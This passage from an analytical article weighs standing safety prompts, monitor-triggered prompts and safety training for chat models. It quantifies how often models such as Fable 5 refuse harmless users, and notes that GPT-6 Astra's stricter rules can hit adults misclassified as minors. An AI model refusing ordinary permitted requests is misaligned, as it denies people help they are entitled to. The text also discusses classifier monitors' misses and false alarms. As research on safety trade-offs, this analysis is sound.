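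A standing system prompt is present in every conversation, so it doesn't depend on a classifier detecting the risk. If the same text worked equally well from the first turn, the failure rate would be 4%. The drawback is that harmless users' conversations all include the text too.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of that drawback. Fable 5 refused none of the harmless single messages about suicide and self-harm without a prompt, and 0.45% with the claude.ai prompt. The estimate uses the earlier example of a million conversations, 1,000 of them risky, and assumes that all the risks concern self-harm and that 50,000 of the harmless conversations touch on the subject. It also assumes that the model fails in 42% of risky conversations without the text and 4% with it, as Fable 5 did. The monitor catches 80% of the risky conversations and raises 9,990 false alarms, all in the 50,000 harmless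 conversations that touch on self-harm.

| | Failures in risky conversations | Extra refusals of harmless users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text always present | 40 | 225 |
| Text added after an alarm | 116 | 45 |

Keeping the text in place prevents 76 more failures and causes 180 more refusals, or about 2.4 extra refusals for each failure prevented. Most operators would accept that for self-harm. A good monitor weakens the case for keeping the text in place. With one that catches 95% of the risky conversations, the alarm-based version would have about 59 failures, and keeping the text in place would cause about 9.5 extra refusals for each further failure prevented.

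Changing the prompt only after an alarm doesn't necessarily mean fewer refusals for harmless users, though. Operators tend to write stronger text for flagged conversations. If that text raised refusals by more than about 2.3 percentage points among the 9,990 false alarms, it would cause more refusals in total than the standing prompt. Fu and colleagues measured an 11-point rise for GPT-5.2, well above that level.

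The estimate covers only one kind of harm and leaves out answers that are stiff or suspicious without being refusals. It also counts all the extra refusals as effects of the safety text, although the claude.ai prompt contains much else. If an operator gave every risk its own permanent paragraph, the prompt would be very long and mostly irrelevant to any given user. Alarms let the operator keep detailed text for rare risks out of ordinary conversations.

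Training may be able to avoid this trade-off altogether. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that text in the prompt mostly makes a model more likely to refuse, and Anthropic's figures for all subjects fit that pattern. With the prompt, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 98.51% of harmful single messages, up from 96.94%, but it also refused 0.49% of harmless ones, up from 0.01%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The two models differ in much more than safety training, so some of the improvement may come from greater general ability.

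### Comparing the methods on the same model

A direct comparison would use one model and the same conversations for every method. Deng and colleagues did something close to this with two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one that answers at once and one that reasons first. They applied four training methods and one method that adds text. The text method, EchoSafe, has the model reflect on earlier cases, stores the lessons and retrieves relevant ones for each new conversation. These are the shares of DailySafe conversations that each version handled safely:

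| Method | Direct version | Reasoning version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No addition | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| VLGuard (training) | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Think-in-Safety (training) | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| MIS (training) | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| SafeGRPO (training) | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| EchoSafe (added text) | 7.9% | 13.0% |

EchoSafe tied for the best result on one version, had the best result on the other, and made both more helpful. VLGuard reduced helpfulness the most, to 0.3% on both versions, so safety training can make a model less useful without making it safer.

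This is weak evidence for added text in general. A gain of 5 percentage points is only about 10 of the 195 conversations, and the best version still failed in 87% of them. The training methods used existing data about other kinds of risk, while EchoSafe built up its lessons during the test, from conversations of the same kind. EchoSafe also has no monitor, so false alarms and misses don't affect when it adds text.

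A test for operators would need at least four versions of one model: the original, one with extra safety training, one with a prompt that is always present, and one that gets the same prompt only after a real monitor raises an alarm. It would also need long conversations, both risky and harmless. None of these studies includes all of these. SaplingGuard's tests, for example, did not change any model weights.

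Companies have less reason than researchers to keep prompt changes and safety training separate, because training can teach a model how to respond to a classifier's warning. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to set a stricter limit for users flagged as potentially high risk, and to refuse a wider range of requests that have both harmless and harmful uses. It also trained Astra to apply stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders, dangerous challenges and romantic role-play when the company knows or predicts that a user is under 18. The signal can be short because the rules are already in the model's weights. It still depends on a prediction about the user, so an adult misclassified as a teenager gets the stricter answers.
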